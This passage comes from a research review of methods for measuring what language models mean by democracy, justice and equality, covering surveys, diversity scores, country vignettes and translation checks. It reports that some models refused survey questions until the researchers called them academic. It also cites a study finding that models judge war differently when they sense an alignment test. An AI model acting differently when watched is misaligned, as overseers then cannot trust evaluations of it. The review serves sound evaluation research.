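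Even when a model's answers vary about as much as people's do, the match is hard to interpret, because 300 answers from one model are not the views of 300 people. The spread of the model's answers depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how often it departs from its most probable answer. At temperature 0 nearly all the answers will be the same, and raising the temperature spreads them out without changing anything the model has learned. Reporting a model's typical answer separately from the spread of its answers is safer.

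Pothugunta and Lalor set the temperature to 0 and varied the answers by using ten models and six prompts instead. Each prompt steered the model towards a particular country. On questions about political culture and regimes, the models' consensus answer, rounded to a whole number, matched the human one on 24% of items in five ethnically diverse countries and 49% in five more homogeneous ones. That difference could be due to chance. The test is strict, since a model answer of 8 counts as a complete miss when the human answer is 7. Only nine of the 25 questions in this group come from the democracy battery, so the result is weak evidence about what the models mean by democracy.

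### Six models from six countries

Ożegalska-Łukasik and Łukasik (2026), in *Artificial Authority*, ran one of the broadest comparisons of models' attitudes to democracy. They chose six models from different countries and asked each one only in its home country's main language. The models, which include GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3, are now well behind the best available. The questions came from four sources:

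- The Right-Wing Authoritarianism scale has ten statements about obedience, tradition and hostility to outsiders.
- The Social Dominance Orientation scale has 16 statements about whether some groups should rank above others.
- Five World Values Survey items ask whether democracy, a strong leader who ignores parliament, army rule, rule by experts and religious law are good ways to govern.
- Nine items from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, ask how important it is to have such things as honest elections, fair courts and an uncensored press.

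The researchers converted the answers so that higher scores are more democratic. They list ranges such as 10 to 90 for the converted scales, but they reversed the authoritarianism scores by subtracting them from 90, so the highest possible result is 80. The table gives the maximum that each conversion allows. The last column is a simple alternative to the published index. It expresses each scale as a percentage of its maximum and weights all scales equally.

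| Model (country, language) | Authoritarianism, max. 80 | Dominance, max. 96 | World Values Survey, max. 15 | Pew, max. 90 | Published index | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLLuM (Poland, Polish) | 80 | 96 | 10 | 90 | 100.0 | 92 |
| Le Chat (France, French) | 78 | 96 | 12 | 90 | 95.7 | 94 |
| ChatGPT (US, English) | 74 | 94 | 14 | 90 | 78.7 | 96 |
| DeepSeek (China, Chinese) | 64 | 94 | 12 | 89 | 33.0 | 89 |
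| GigaChat (Russia, Russian) | 64 | 85 | 9.5 | 90 | 19.8 | 83 |
| JAIS (UAE, Arabic) | 52 | 92 | 14 | 89 | 0.0 | 88 |

The raw scores don't support as large a gap between models from democracies and the rest as the published index seems to show. The researchers built the index with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores along which the models differ most. They combined the first two components, weighting each by the share of the variation it explained, and rescaled the result so that the lowest model got 0 and the highest 100. The scores would have spanned that full range even if all six models had been nearly identical.

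A bigger problem is that the index gives almost no weight to the World Values Survey score, the only scale with direct questions about alternatives to democracy. A more democratic answer about army rule or strong leaders lowers the first component, in which this score has the opposite sign to the authoritarianism and Pew scores. The same answer raises the index through the second component, and the two effects almost cancel. A recalculation from the table reproduces all six index values with standardised scores weighted 0.44 for authoritarianism, 0.37 for dominance, 0.27 for Pew and −0.005 for the World Values Survey. JAIS ties with ChatGPT for the highest World Values Survey score but comes last overall, while PLLuM has the second-lowest and comes first.

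Pew scores range only from 89 to 90, but they strongly affect the index because standardising divides each scale by its own spread, which enlarges this small gap. One Pew point adds about 26 points to the index. If DeepSeek had answered 10 instead of 9 to one question, its index score would have risen from 33 to 59, with the weights held fixed.

With equal weights, ChatGPT ranks first and GigaChat last, and all six models score between 83 and 96. Equal weights have no strong justification either, but the ranking changes too much with the method to be evidence about the models.

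Ożegalska-Łukasik and Łukasik argue that the results match public opinion in each model's home country. For instance, they link ChatGPT's third place to Americans' unusual tolerance for a strong leader unchecked by parliament, which 23% of Americans consider a good system, compared with 12% of the French. But ChatGPT outscored both European models on the scale that includes the strong-leader question. In China, over 90% of respondents call a democratic system a good way to govern, which seems to conflict with DeepSeek's low index. Ożegalska-Łukasik and Łukasik explain this by saying that Chinese respondents understand democracy as the state defines it. Lu and Shi's survey makes that plausible, but one could have used the same data just as easily to explain a high score.

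The design also can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the language. Only GigaChat answered in Russian, and it answered in no other language, so its lower scores could come from its developer's training, the Russian text it learned from, or the translated questions. Separating these would require asking several models in several languages, as later studies did.

### What the models wrote

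Some of the study's results don't depend on the index. All six models gave the Pew principles almost the highest possible ratings, which is strong evidence of endorsement in all six languages. The largest gap in the raw scores, between PLLuM's 80 and JAIS's 52 on authoritarianism, is also real. But the scale mixes politics with social conservatism (one statement is that gays and lesbians are as healthy and moral as anybody else), so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model favours authoritarian government.

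The researchers asked the models to justify every rating, and these justifications come closer to meaning than the Pew scores do. They also differed more. ChatGPT, Le Chat and PLLuM wrote mostly about rights, accountability and the rule of law. DeepSeek and JAIS more often defended democratic safeguards as a means to order. DeepSeek called equal development opportunities "key to maintaining long-term social stability". Two models could therefore give a principle the same rating while one treats it as something citizens are owed and the other as a way to maintain order. Ożegalska-Łukasik and Łukasik illustrate these styles with quotations but give no counts, so it is unclear how consistent the styles are. The differences are a good reason to test whether the models would judge a stable but unfree country differently.

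JAIS at first declined to answer three questions and GigaChat one, but both answered after the researchers added that the question was for academic purposes. DeepSeek's website showed the model's answers to nine questions, including ones on army rule, press censorship and opposition parties, then deleted them after a few seconds. Five of the nine were Pew items, so DeepSeek's near-perfect Pew score must include ratings for questions whose answers the website would have deleted for an ordinary user. A researcher who runs the model without the website measures something different from what the public gets, and should say which of the two the results describe.

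### ChatGPT and DeepSeek

In *Chatbots' Soft Power* (2025), Hakimov, Rohner and Boboshin compared ChatGPT and DeepSeek using questions derived from the World Values Survey. According to Ożegalska-Łukasik and Łukasik's summary, both models' answers strongly supported democracy in principle. ChatGPT's answers emphasised free elections and human rights and were often 35 to 60 percent more liberal than those of the median respondent in the societies surveyed. DeepSeek's answers were more accepting of strong leaders and rejected military rule less firmly.

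Percentages like these depend heavily on how researchers build the index, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. The direction fits the table above, where DeepSeek scores 12 and ChatGPT 14 on the World Values Survey items. Both results measure what a model endorses rather than what it means by democracy, since a model could rate military rule "fairly good" and still say it is the opposite of democracy.

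Hakimov and colleagues also found small shifts in ChatGPT's answers over time, including slightly less emphasis on elections and gender equality. Companies often update their models and don't always announce it, so a survey of a model needs to report its date and the exact version tested.

### The item on free elections

To show what each model means by democracy, the most useful results would be its separate ratings for the nine features of democracy. Han and Liu give part of this. They tested GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek v3, and ranked all 260 questions by how much the models' average answers differed. The models differed most on whether choosing leaders in free elections is an essential characteristic of democracy, and least on a factual question about what Amnesty International does.

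This is surprising because human respondents rated this feature highest. Han and Liu suggest that the models diverged because the question calls for a value judgement, but so does the item on army takeovers, on which people are far more divided. The length of the scale may explain part of the result, since averages can differ more on a ten-point scale than on one with three or four options. But that wouldn't explain why the models diverged more on this item than on the survey's other ten-point questions.

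There are at least two other explanations. One or more models may treat elections as less central to democracy, as in the guardianship reading, or a model may have misread the format, for example by treating 1 as "yes". The first thing to check would be each model's average, which the main text doesn't give. An average close to 1 would make a misreading more likely, while an average of 6 or 7 with sensible written reasons would suggest a different conception of democracy. The reversed scale described above would also help to distinguish the two explanations.

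### Unstable and artificial answers

Röttger and colleagues made the best-known case against this method in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024). They studied the Political Compass Test, an online quiz that asks how far people agree with a series of political statements. Most earlier studies had forced models to pick one of the quiz's options. Models gave substantially different answers when they were not forced to choose, and their answers changed again when they could reply at length. The answers also varied with how the prompt forced a choice and with small changes in wording. A researcher who had used only one version of the test would have reported a political position that another version contradicted.

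Khan and colleagues (2025) later found similar problems with cultural surveys. They reported that models' apparent cultural values changed with how a question was presented, and that agreement with a culture on some issues didn't predict agreement on others. If the same is true of contested words, researchers can't infer a model's conception of justice from its answers about democracy.

Repeated sampling addresses part of this objection if researchers spread the repetitions over different prompts. If a researcher can collect 300 answers to the free-elections item, asking one version 300 times would estimate the share of 10s to within about six percentage points, but only for that version. The researcher could instead use ten wordings, each with the scale in both directions, and ask each of the 20 versions 15 times. If the average stays between 9.0 and 9.4 across all the versions, the wording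 and scale direction hardly matter. If it ranges from 4 to 9, the model has no stable rating, and a precise estimate from a single version would have been misleading.

The instability probably varies from question to question. Han and Liu found that most of their items produced a similar spread of answers after translation into Chinese, but a minority shifted a good deal. Röttger and colleagues recommended making local rather than global claims about models' values, and Pothugunta and Lalor repeat this advice. For example, a researcher would report that in 20 versions of an English prompt a model rated free elections above 9, rather than that it "has liberal values".

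The questionnaires are public, so a model may have learned the usual answers along with the questions, as Ożegalska-Łukasik and Łukasik acknowledge. Sampling more responses doesn't solve this problem. Newly written questions would reduce the risk, but researchers would then have to survey people again to get a benchmark.

It also doesn't make the task realistic. People ask models to explain a constitution or comment on an essay, but rarely for a rating from 1 to 10. GigaChat, for example, gave some non-democratic forms of government firmly negative ratings, but wrote in its explanations that the evaluation depends on the context. Someone who asked the same thing in ordinary conversation would probably have received only the hedged explanation.

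## Testing the definitions a model gives and the verdicts it reaches

Researchers can collect thousands of a model's written explanations of democracy and count the conceptions in them. These explanations contain definitions and examples that a rating leaves out. Researchers can also describe a country and ask the model whether it is a democracy. The model's verdicts show what it treats as democratic in practice, which may differ from the definition it gives.

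### Counting claims and conceptions

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, developed a method for measuring how varied a model's written answers are:

1. They put each topic into 200 prompt templates written by people, such as a request for an essay about it, and collected the answers.
2. Another model split the answers into single claims, working through three sentences at a time.
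3. A program put two claims in the same cluster if each implied the other.
4. They calculated the Hill–Shannon diversity of the clusters, a score that ecologists use for the variety of species.

Many earlier studies measured how similar two texts are, but a sentence and its negation can score as very similar. Wright and colleagues found a similarity of 0.94 between "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and the same sentence with "not" added. A researcher who grouped answers by similarity could easily put "a one-party state can be a democracy" in the same group as its denial.

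If p is the share of claims in each cluster, the diversity score is

D = exp(−Σ p ln p)

The effective number of conceptions is the exponential of the entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers that express each conception. Suppose a model defines democracy 200 times, and 80% of its definitions are electoral, 10% participatory, 5% egalitarian and 5% guardianship. The entropy is 0.179 + 0.230 + 0.150 + 0.150, or about 0.71, and its exponential is about 2.0. The answers are therefore about as varied as if they were split evenly between two conceptions.

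A simple count would give 4 here. It would also give 4 if 97% of the definitions were electoral and the other three conceptions made up 1% each, although the effective number would be only 1.2. The effective number doesn't show which conceptions are common. A model with 80% guardianship definitions and the same smaller shares would also score 2.0, so researchers need to publish the shares as well.

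The number of answers matters too. A model with many rare readings needs a larger sample before they all appear, so equal samples make it look less varied than it is. Wright and colleagues corrected for this by estimating coverage, the share of a model's output that belongs to clusters already seen. With n claims, f₁ clusters that contain one claim and f₂ that contain two,

coverage = 1 − (f₁/n) × (n − 1)f₁ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂)

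For example, if 200 claims include 20 clusters of one claim and 10 clusters of two, coverage is about 0.90, so about a tenth of the model's next claims would be new. The researchers randomly removed claims from the better-covered samples until coverage was equal, then compared the scores.

### What the counts show about democracy

Wright and colleagues applied the method to 27 models and 155 topics, mostly people and events from 12 countries. This produced 1.7 million answers and 70 million claims. The newest model was GPT-5, from August 2025, so the results don't cover the current generation of models.

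Every model's output was less varied than the top 40 Google results for the same topics. GPT-5 came closest, with an average score of 2,621 against at least 3,110 for the search results. The gap shows the variety readers might lose if they asked a model instead of visiting the pages. It doesn't show that a model is narrower than a single writer, because the web pages had many authors.

Variety has grown over time in most model families, though not in the Qwen models. GPT-5 scored more than five times as high as GPT-4o, which was released a year earlier. Larger models were less varied than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more of their training text. Giving models search results increased variety considerably.

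The researchers also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in local languages. For five of the eight countries tested, the claims reflected the English articles significantly more than the local ones, and the reverse was true for no country. All the prompts were in English, so the results apply only to what the models tell people who write to them in English.

Democracy and free speech were among the topics, but Wright and colleagues give no separate diversity score for either. They show only the five largest clusters of claims for each, pooled across all the models. These clusters contain broad information, and the fifth is at most about half the size of the largest. The general trends may or may not hold for these two topics.

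Even a separate score would not show how many conceptions of democracy a model uses. An essay on Athens, the secret ballot, women's suffrage and independent courts makes many different claims that all fit one electoral and liberal conception. A model could therefore score in the thousands if the score counts claims, but close to 1 if it counts conceptions.

To measure conceptions of democracy, researchers would have to sort whole definitions instead of claims. They would also need a rule for answers that mention elections, rights, participation and equality in one sentence, as many encyclopedic definitions do. A reasonable rule is to record only the features described as necessary for democracy, since a list of things associated with democracy doesn't show which conception the model uses.

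### Narrow by default

To judge whether an effective number of 2.0 is high or low, researchers need to know how people would answer the same prompt. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,039 short essays that people had written for 195 debates in the *New York Times* with five leading models' responses to the same debate questions. Among the human essays, 65.3% of main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% for the models.

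The 3.4% is based on one representative argument per model in each debate, so it measures agreement between companies' models, not the variety within one model. The human figure probably overstates the variety in public opinion, because the newspaper invited the writers and presumably wanted them to disagree. Even so, the large gap suggests that asking several models for an opinion adds less variety than one might expect.

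When Kim and colleagues asked for a set of deliberately different essays, a typical model produced only about half of the distinct arguments that people made. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, distinguish the variety in ordinary use from the variety researchers can get by asking for it. They asked models ten times to prove that there are infinitely many primes and got only Euclid's proof, although at least 200 proofs exist.

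The definition a model gives by default for a contested word can differ from the definitions it can explain, so a researcher needs to test both. For democracy, the researcher can ask for a definition 100 times, then separately ask the model to explain several rival definitions. If the model gives an electoral definition 95 times but explains the guardianship view accurately on request, its default definition is narrow even though it can explain others.

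### Judging unnamed countries

A model's general statements may not predict its verdicts on cases. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested nine models on abstract questionnaire items and on real Swiss ballot proposals, and found that the models' apparent political position differed between the two. Similarly, a model might define democracy by elections but call any country with good public services democratic.

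Verdicts on real countries are hard to interpret. An answer to "Is China an autocracy?" may depend on what the model has read about China, or on training to be careful with sensitive subjects, as well as on what it means by the word. Leaving the country unnamed removes most of this. A researcher can describe a country with or without competitive elections and with good or poor welfare provision, and ask many times whether it is a democracy. Here are invented percentages of "yes" answers:

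| | Good welfare | Poor welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive elections | 95% | 88% |
| No competitive elections | 20% | 6% |

The weight of a feature is the average change in the percentage of "yes" answers when only that feature changes. Elections add 75 points where welfare is good (95 − 20) and 82 where it is poor (88 − 6), for a weight of 78.5. Welfare adds 7 points with elections and 14 without, for a weight of 10.5. This model's conception of democracy is mainly electoral, although 20% of its answers for the one-party state with good clinics are "yes".

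Suppose a second model gives the same definition of democracy, but its percentages, in the same order, are 90, 55, 60 and 15. Elections then have a weight of 35 and welfare 40. Only the verdicts would show that the second model treats welfare as at least as important as elections.

### The human version of the test

In *People Consistently View Elections and Civil Liberties as Key Components of Democracy*, Chu, Williamson and Yeung gave a larger version of this test to 6,150 people in Egypt, India, Italy, Japan, Thailand and the United States in 2023. Respondents read about two imaginary countries and chose the more democratic one. The descriptions covered nine features, each set at random to one of three levels. Elections, for example, could be free and fair, biased towards the party in power, or absent.

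People were 17 percentage points more likely to choose a country with free elections than one with no elections. Strong civil liberties added 16 points, equal rights for men and women 14, and rough equality between rich and poor 10. Whether citizens obeyed the government and whether experts influenced policy made little difference. Elections and civil liberties were among the top three features in all six countries.

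These results seem to conflict with the World Values Survey, in which Egyptians gave high ratings to authoritarian features such as obedience. Chu and colleagues argue that asking people to compare whole countries shows what they put first and makes it harder for them to give the answer that sounds right. Differences in samples and wording may also explain part of the gap. A model that gave obedience almost no weight would match Egyptians' answers in the country comparisons but not in the World Values Survey.

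The human weight of 17 points is not directly comparable with the invented 78.5. Even someone who looked only at elections would give them a weight of about 67 points in the human test, because the two countries would have the same kind of election a third of the time, and the choice between them would then be a toss-up. People taking the test also had eight other features to consider. Chu and colleagues did not survey China or Vietnam, where they think people's understanding of democracy may be further from the traditional one, so there is still no benchmark for the guardianship reading.

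### Making the verdicts easier to interpret

If a country is described as having no elections and the description leaves out the press, a model may infer that there is censorship too. Some of the weight attributed to elections would then come from civil liberties. Chu and colleagues varied elections and civil liberties separately to avoid this. The two-feature test could instead describe every country as having the same moderately free press.

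Researchers should also repeat the test with a different question, such as whether the country is well governed. If the weights stay the same, the model may be using "democracy" as a general term of praise. People do distinguish between a democratic country and a desirable one. In another study in the same six countries, Chu and the same colleagues asked respondents where they would rather live. Safety and free elections came first, ahead of civil liberties, and many people would have given up elections to avoid a dangerous society but not to become richer.

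The main precedent with models is about war. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) asked 20 models to decide whether to start a war, given high or low values for five factors, including the chance of success and civilian deaths. Each model judged all 32 combinations ten times in each of two conditions, for a total of 12,800 answers. The method works for any word whose criteria a researcher can list. But the paper found that models judge war differently when tested for alignment, so their verdicts on other subjects may also change when the task looks like a test. It would therefore be sensible to place some of the unnamed countries in ordinary requests, such as editing a student's essay.

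### Verdicts about justice

A single verdict about justice can fit several conceptions of it. Neuman points out that a model might recommend redistribution either to give priority to the worst off or to increase total welfare. Testing more cases can separate these conceptions. Rawls's principles and a simple preference for equality both favour prospects of (20, 20, 20) over (15, 40, 50). If the choice is instead between (20, 20, 20) and (21, 60, 60), Rawls's principles favour the unequal arrangement because the worst off gain a point, while strict equality still favours the equal one. A utilitarian would choose the unequal arrangement in both cases because its total is higher.

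Even a consistent pattern may hold for only one kind of choice. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' allocations with human values. It reviews experiments in which avoiding inequality, giving priority to the worst off, maximising welfare and mixtures of these all help to describe people's behaviour. Models are probably at least as hard to classify as people.

Neuman also proposes replacing familiar groups with invented ones, such as the Orins, Belans and Taves, and giving each an income, a level of health and a population size. If the verdict changes when only the names are changed to real ethnic or religious ones, the model is responding to the names. A harder version reverses the usual hierarchy, making the historically dominant group the poorest. A model that follows Rawls should favour whichever group is worst off.

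### Reading "unbiased" as "the same for everyone"

There is more evidence on equality, where the main dispute is whether fairness requires treating every group alike. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) found that 32 of 37 earlier fairness tests for language models rewarded ignoring group differences. They wrote 16,000 questions for eight new tests. In half of them, the answer they counted as correct treats groups differently. For example, a synagogue is allowed to restrict its search for an executive director to Reform Jews, although most employers are not allowed to hire by religion.

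Wang and colleagues used two scores. Difference awareness is the share of questions calling for different treatment that the model answers correctly. Contextual awareness is the share of correct answers among those in which the model treats groups differently. Suppose a model correctly distinguishes groups in 600 of 1,000 cases where it should, and also distinguishes them in 200 of 1,000 cases where it shouldn't. Its difference awareness is 0.60 and its contextual awareness is 600/800, or 0.75. A model that guesses at random scores a third on both.

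The researchers tested ten models from 2024. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Telling models to be unbiased lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation answered, when given that instruction, that neither sex was.

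This suggests that the models treated "unbiased" as meaning "making no distinctions", even when the question was about facts. One prompt included a statement that using any protected characteristic was illegal. This amounts to an instruction to ignore differences, so the responses to it are weak evidence of how the models interpret "unbiased" on their own. Responses to a milder prompt, with only a request for an unbiased answer without stereotypes, are better evidence.

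Half of the tests have factual answers, on matters such as US law or employment figures, so a wrong answer is an error. The other half depend on values. In one, the model must say whether there should be a greater effort to increase the share of Black Americans or white Americans in an occupation, and "no additional effort" counts as wrong where a group is underrepresented. Someone who believes fairness means identical treatment would choose that answer deliberately. When the aim is to measure a model's conception of equality, a low score on these questions is therefore evidence of its view rather than a failure.

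That finding may depend heavily on the prompt. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) gave Gemma 2 9B the same tests with 22 combinations of prompt wording. The model's difference awareness on affirmative action ranged from 0.02 to 0.83.

*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models use a shortcut instead of judging whether a difference matters. Its method frames the choice between equal and different treatment as a choice between two principles named after Rawls's, "Liberty" and "Difference". This method produced the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. The models seem to have been able to judge when a difference matters, but to have needed prompting to do so.

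### Recognising other people's conceptions

LePhilBench, a test of legal philosophy, provides stronger evidence that models know the alternatives. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) took the majority opinion and the dissent from each of 110 US Supreme Court cases. Three people with legal training read all 220 opinions. For each opinion, they went through 14 pairs of opposing views and marked which of the two views it reflected, or "hard to say". One pair is formal equality, where the law treats everyone the same, and substantive equality, where it may treat groups differently to correct disadvantages. Ten models from 2026 then did the same task.

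The annotators agreed with one another 69% of the time, and the models agreed with them almost as often. On the five pairs where people agreed most, the annotators matched one another 76% to 81% of the time and the models matched them 75% to 79% of the time. The models also chose "hard to say" more often where people disagreed. A model that always explains equality as identical treatment may therefore still have learned the alternative, since similar models can recognise it in a judge's writing.

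However, the trained annotators agreed least on the pair of formal and substantive equality. They matched one another only 50.8% of the time, and the models matched them nearly as often, at 48.2%. This is too little agreement to show that either the annotators or the models identified the judges' views correctly. The pair for freedom sets negative liberty against social order, so it measures how much a judge values freedom rather than which conception of freedom the judge holds.

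In a second task, the models predicted how an unnamed judge would decide a case, using only a numerical profile of the judge's earlier views. Their accuracy averaged 62%, and the best model reached 71%, compared with 50% without the profile. This suggests that models can reason from a conception they are given. The result is harder to interpret because, without a profile, the models' answers matched the Court's actual decision 91% of the time, and Zheng and colleagues think the models mostly recalled it.

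### When a model codes the answers

Verdicts of "yes" or "no" are easy to count, but researchers have to sort thousands of free-text definitions by the conception each one expresses. They increasingly give this job, known as coding, to another model, which has its own default reading of the word. Suppose an answer defines democracy as a system where "the people are masters of the country and the government heeds them". A coder with an electoral reading might assume that the people are masters because they vote, and file the answer under electoral democracy. Frederic Schaffer criticized analysts for making the same kind of assumption when they counted *kalayaan* as civil liberties.

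The usual remedy is a codebook, a document that defines every category. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) warns that a model may ignore these definitions and rely on what it learned about the category in pretraining. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) includes a definition of at most ten words in its prompts so that the model applies the researchers' concept rather than the everyday one. Ten words may be enough for a simple category, but a definition of guardianship democracy would need to explain how to classify an answer that praises both wise leaders and elections.

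Researchers can check whether a model follows the codebook by changing the category names. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) gave every category in three political codebooks another category's name. On party manifestos, a Mistral model's score (1 is perfect) fell only from 0.55 to 0.49 when the definitions and worked examples both matched the new names. When the definitions and examples conflicted, it fell to 0.26 or 0.02, depending on which of them had changed. The model could follow the new names when the definitions and examples agreed, but a definition alone did not reliably control its coding. To test contested words, a researcher could rename the categories K, L and M and see whether the results stay the same.

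A coder can be accurate overall and still be seriously biased against one conception. Suppose 80% of a model's definitions are electoral and 20% are guardianship. The coder classifies every electoral definition correctly but labels half of the guardianship definitions as electoral. It is 90% accurate, yet it reports shares of 90% and 10%, and the effective number of conceptions falls from 1.65 to 1.38. A researcher who has measured the error for each conception can estimate the true guardianship share by doubling the reported 10%, because the coder finds only half of those definitions.

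Measuring those errors requires answers that people have coded by hand. Kim and colleagues had two members of their team judge whether the arguments in each of 100 pairs substantially overlapped, and their model coder agreed with each person on 93% of the pairs. This is reassuring for that task, but when a word is contested, people from one research group may make the same mistakes as the model. At least some of the human coders should come from the traditions being studied.

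Disagreement can come from the written definition as well as from the model. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a codebook for politicians' claims of credit whose author reported agreement of 0.78, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. Much of the original agreement probably came from what coders learned in training sessions that wasn't in the written rules. If people can't apply a definition of substantive equality consistently, replacing the model won't resolve the disagreement.

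A model's agreement with a well-known dataset is weaker evidence of its accuracy if it saw the dataset in training. In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, Songhori (2026) had models score the power of state and society in 12 countries over time. Their scores for Chinese society had a correlation of 0.89 with V-Dem's civil society index. Songhori treats this only as evidence of consistency, because the models had probably seen V-Dem's ratings in training. A better way to test a model used as a coder is to have it classify new definitions that it could not have seen before, each written to express a known conception.

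## Changing only the language of the prompt

A model that calls a one-party state undemocratic in English might give a different answer in Chinese or Arabic, or the same answer for a different reason. Researchers can check this by asking the same model the same question in several languages and comparing the answers. However, they often change other things along with the language, and the translated question may differ slightly in meaning from the original.

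### Separating language, country and nationality

A researcher who asks about the United States in English and about China in Chinese changes both the language and the country, so either could explain a difference in the answers. Telling the model to answer as a Chinese citizen adds a third possible explanation.

To separate these factors, the researcher can write 18 versions of each question, combining two languages (English and Chinese), three countries (China, the United States and an unnamed one) and three nationalities (Chinese, American and none). The two versions with an unnamed country and no nationality show whether the default reading depends on the language. The other 16 help explain the result. For example, the model might give the same answers about the unnamed country in both languages but call China democratic more often in Chinese. The language would then have affected its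 answers about China, not its general standard for democracy.

It also helps to record which language the model reasons in, because translating the prompt doesn't always change it. When Songhori translated prompts about the power of state and society into Chinese, Persian and other languages, the models often still wrote their reasoning in English. The output fields stayed in English, which may have encouraged this.

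### Minzhu and shura

The usual Chinese word for democracy, *minzhu*, combines the characters for "people" and "master". Shih explains in *How do we translate the meaning of democracy across cultural divides?* that the word referred to princes, the people's masters, in the ancient chronicle *Zuo zhuan*. The modern word means that the people are their own masters.

Shih argues that Confucian thought blurs this distinction. A prince rules by the Mandate of Heaven, and Heaven sees and hears what the people see and hear, so a prince who exploits them will lose the mandate. The people can leave for a more benevolent ruler, but they have no right to limit what their ruler does. According to Shih, this idea inspires the Communist Party's interpretation of democracy, although modern borders make leaving much harder.

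Most Chinese respondents in Lu and Shi's survey understood democracy as guardianship. A word's history doesn't settle what people mean by it today, but this result suggests that the older idea may still matter. It is a good reason to test whether a model uses *minzhu* and "democracy" in the same sense.

A researcher translating "democracy" into Arabic has to choose between *dimuqratiyya* and *shura*. *Dimuqratiyya* is a loanword from European languages, like *demokaraasi* in Senegal. *Shura* means "consultation" and appears in the Quran, which praises believers who settle their affairs by consulting one another. Some Muslim thinkers present *shura* as an Islamic form of democracy, while others point out that a ruler can consult people and then ignore them. Translating "democracy" as *shura* would change the question, because an unelected king who listens to his advisers might satisfy a weak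 reading of *shura*. *Dimuqratiyya* is closer to the English word, but a researcher who uses only that word may miss what some Arabic speakers demand of their rulers when they talk about *shura*.

Mistranslation is a flaw in the test, but real differences in usage are among the things it is meant to find. If Chinese speakers apply *minzhu* to governments that English speakers wouldn't call democratic, a model that does the same in Chinese has learned the language well.

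### Checking the translation

One check is to repeat the test with a different translation. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave five models the Political Compass Test in English, Spanish and French. They first used the test's official translations, then new ones from DeepL, a translation program. DeepL worded 55 of the 62 Spanish statements differently. With the official translations, 13 differences between languages were robust, meaning they didn't depend on a few particular statements. Twelve of these kept their direction and remained robust with the new translations.

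The official translators' choices therefore can't explain most of the language effect, but they do affect individual results. On an economic scale from −10 (left) to 10 (right), Qwen 2.5 scored 0.3 points further left in Spanish than in French with the official translations, but 1.1 points further right with DeepL's.

Another check is back-translation, in which a second translator turns the translated text back into the original language. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (*Clash of Languages*, 2026) checked 1,770 short phrases in 15 languages this way, using two translation models, and had another model judge whether each phrase matched the English. Both kinds of check flagged 124 phrases, none of which was the name of a topic, such as "democracy".

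Back-translation is good at finding wrong words, but it can't detect rival conceptions of democracy. "Democracy" translates as *minzhu*, and *minzhu* translates back as "democracy", so the translation passes the check even if Chinese and English speakers apply the two words to different governments.

A researcher could test the effect of word choice more directly by asking about *dimuqratiyya*, *shura* and "rule by the people" in separate Arabic prompts. If the Arabic answers differ from one another as much as they differ from the English ones, word choice could account for the whole gap between the languages.

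Amayuelas and colleagues did something similar with the word "about", using five near-synonyms for it in their prompts. Swapping one for another moved the slant of the models' text by 0.163 units on their scale, compared with 0.284 for changing the language. The language effect is larger, but the choice between two ways of saying "about" probably matters much less than the choice between *dimuqratiyya* and *shura*.

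### Defining the word

The most informative check is to include the same definition of the word in the prompt in every language. If the gap between languages then disappears, it probably came from the word meaning different things in different languages.

Suppose a country has several parties and good public services, but the ruling party controls most television. A model calls it a democracy 35% of the time in English and 60% in Chinese. The researcher then adds to both prompts that, for this question, a democracy is a country where citizens can vote the government out. The rates become 40% and 43%, so the gap falls from 25 points to 3. Most of the original gap came from the different standards the model used in the two languages when the prompt didn't define democracy. If the gap had stayed near 25 points, the researcher would look for another cause, such as a tendency to say "yes" more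 often in Chinese.

The case has to remain debatable after the researcher adds the definition. If the country has no elections, this definition settles the answer, so the gap would vanish whatever had caused it. The researcher also has to translate the definition, so "vote the government out" is better than a phrase like "free political competition", whose words are themselves contested.

Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, used a control of this kind for the phrase "role model" rather than a political word. They asked three language models to name role models from 20 countries, with and without a definition of a role model as a good example to others. The table shows the percentage of named politicians that another model classified as authoritarian.

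| Model | No definition, English | No definition, Mandarin | Definition, English | Definition, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.3 | 42.9 | 31.2 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 33.3 | 62.5 | 18.8 | 35.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.8 | 63.6 | 26.7 | 66.7 |

Defining "role model" closed the gap between languages for GPT-4o, nearly halved it for DeepSeek V3 and slightly widened it for Llama 4 Maverick. Taken at face value, the meaning of the term explains all of the gap for GPT-4o, some of it for DeepSeek V3 and none of it for Llama 4 Maverick.

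The numbers are probably too small to support such precise conclusions. If a model names two or three people per country and about a third of them are politicians, each percentage is calculated from fewer than 20 people, and reclassifying one person would change it by at least five percentage points. The method is sound, but someone would need to repeat it with "democracy" and many more answers.

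### Agreement with political statements

Most comparisons between languages measure endorsement. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave eight models the F-scale, a set of 30 statements that psychologists published in 1950 to measure authoritarian attitudes. One statement is that obedience and respect for authority are the most important virtues for children to learn. The models rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

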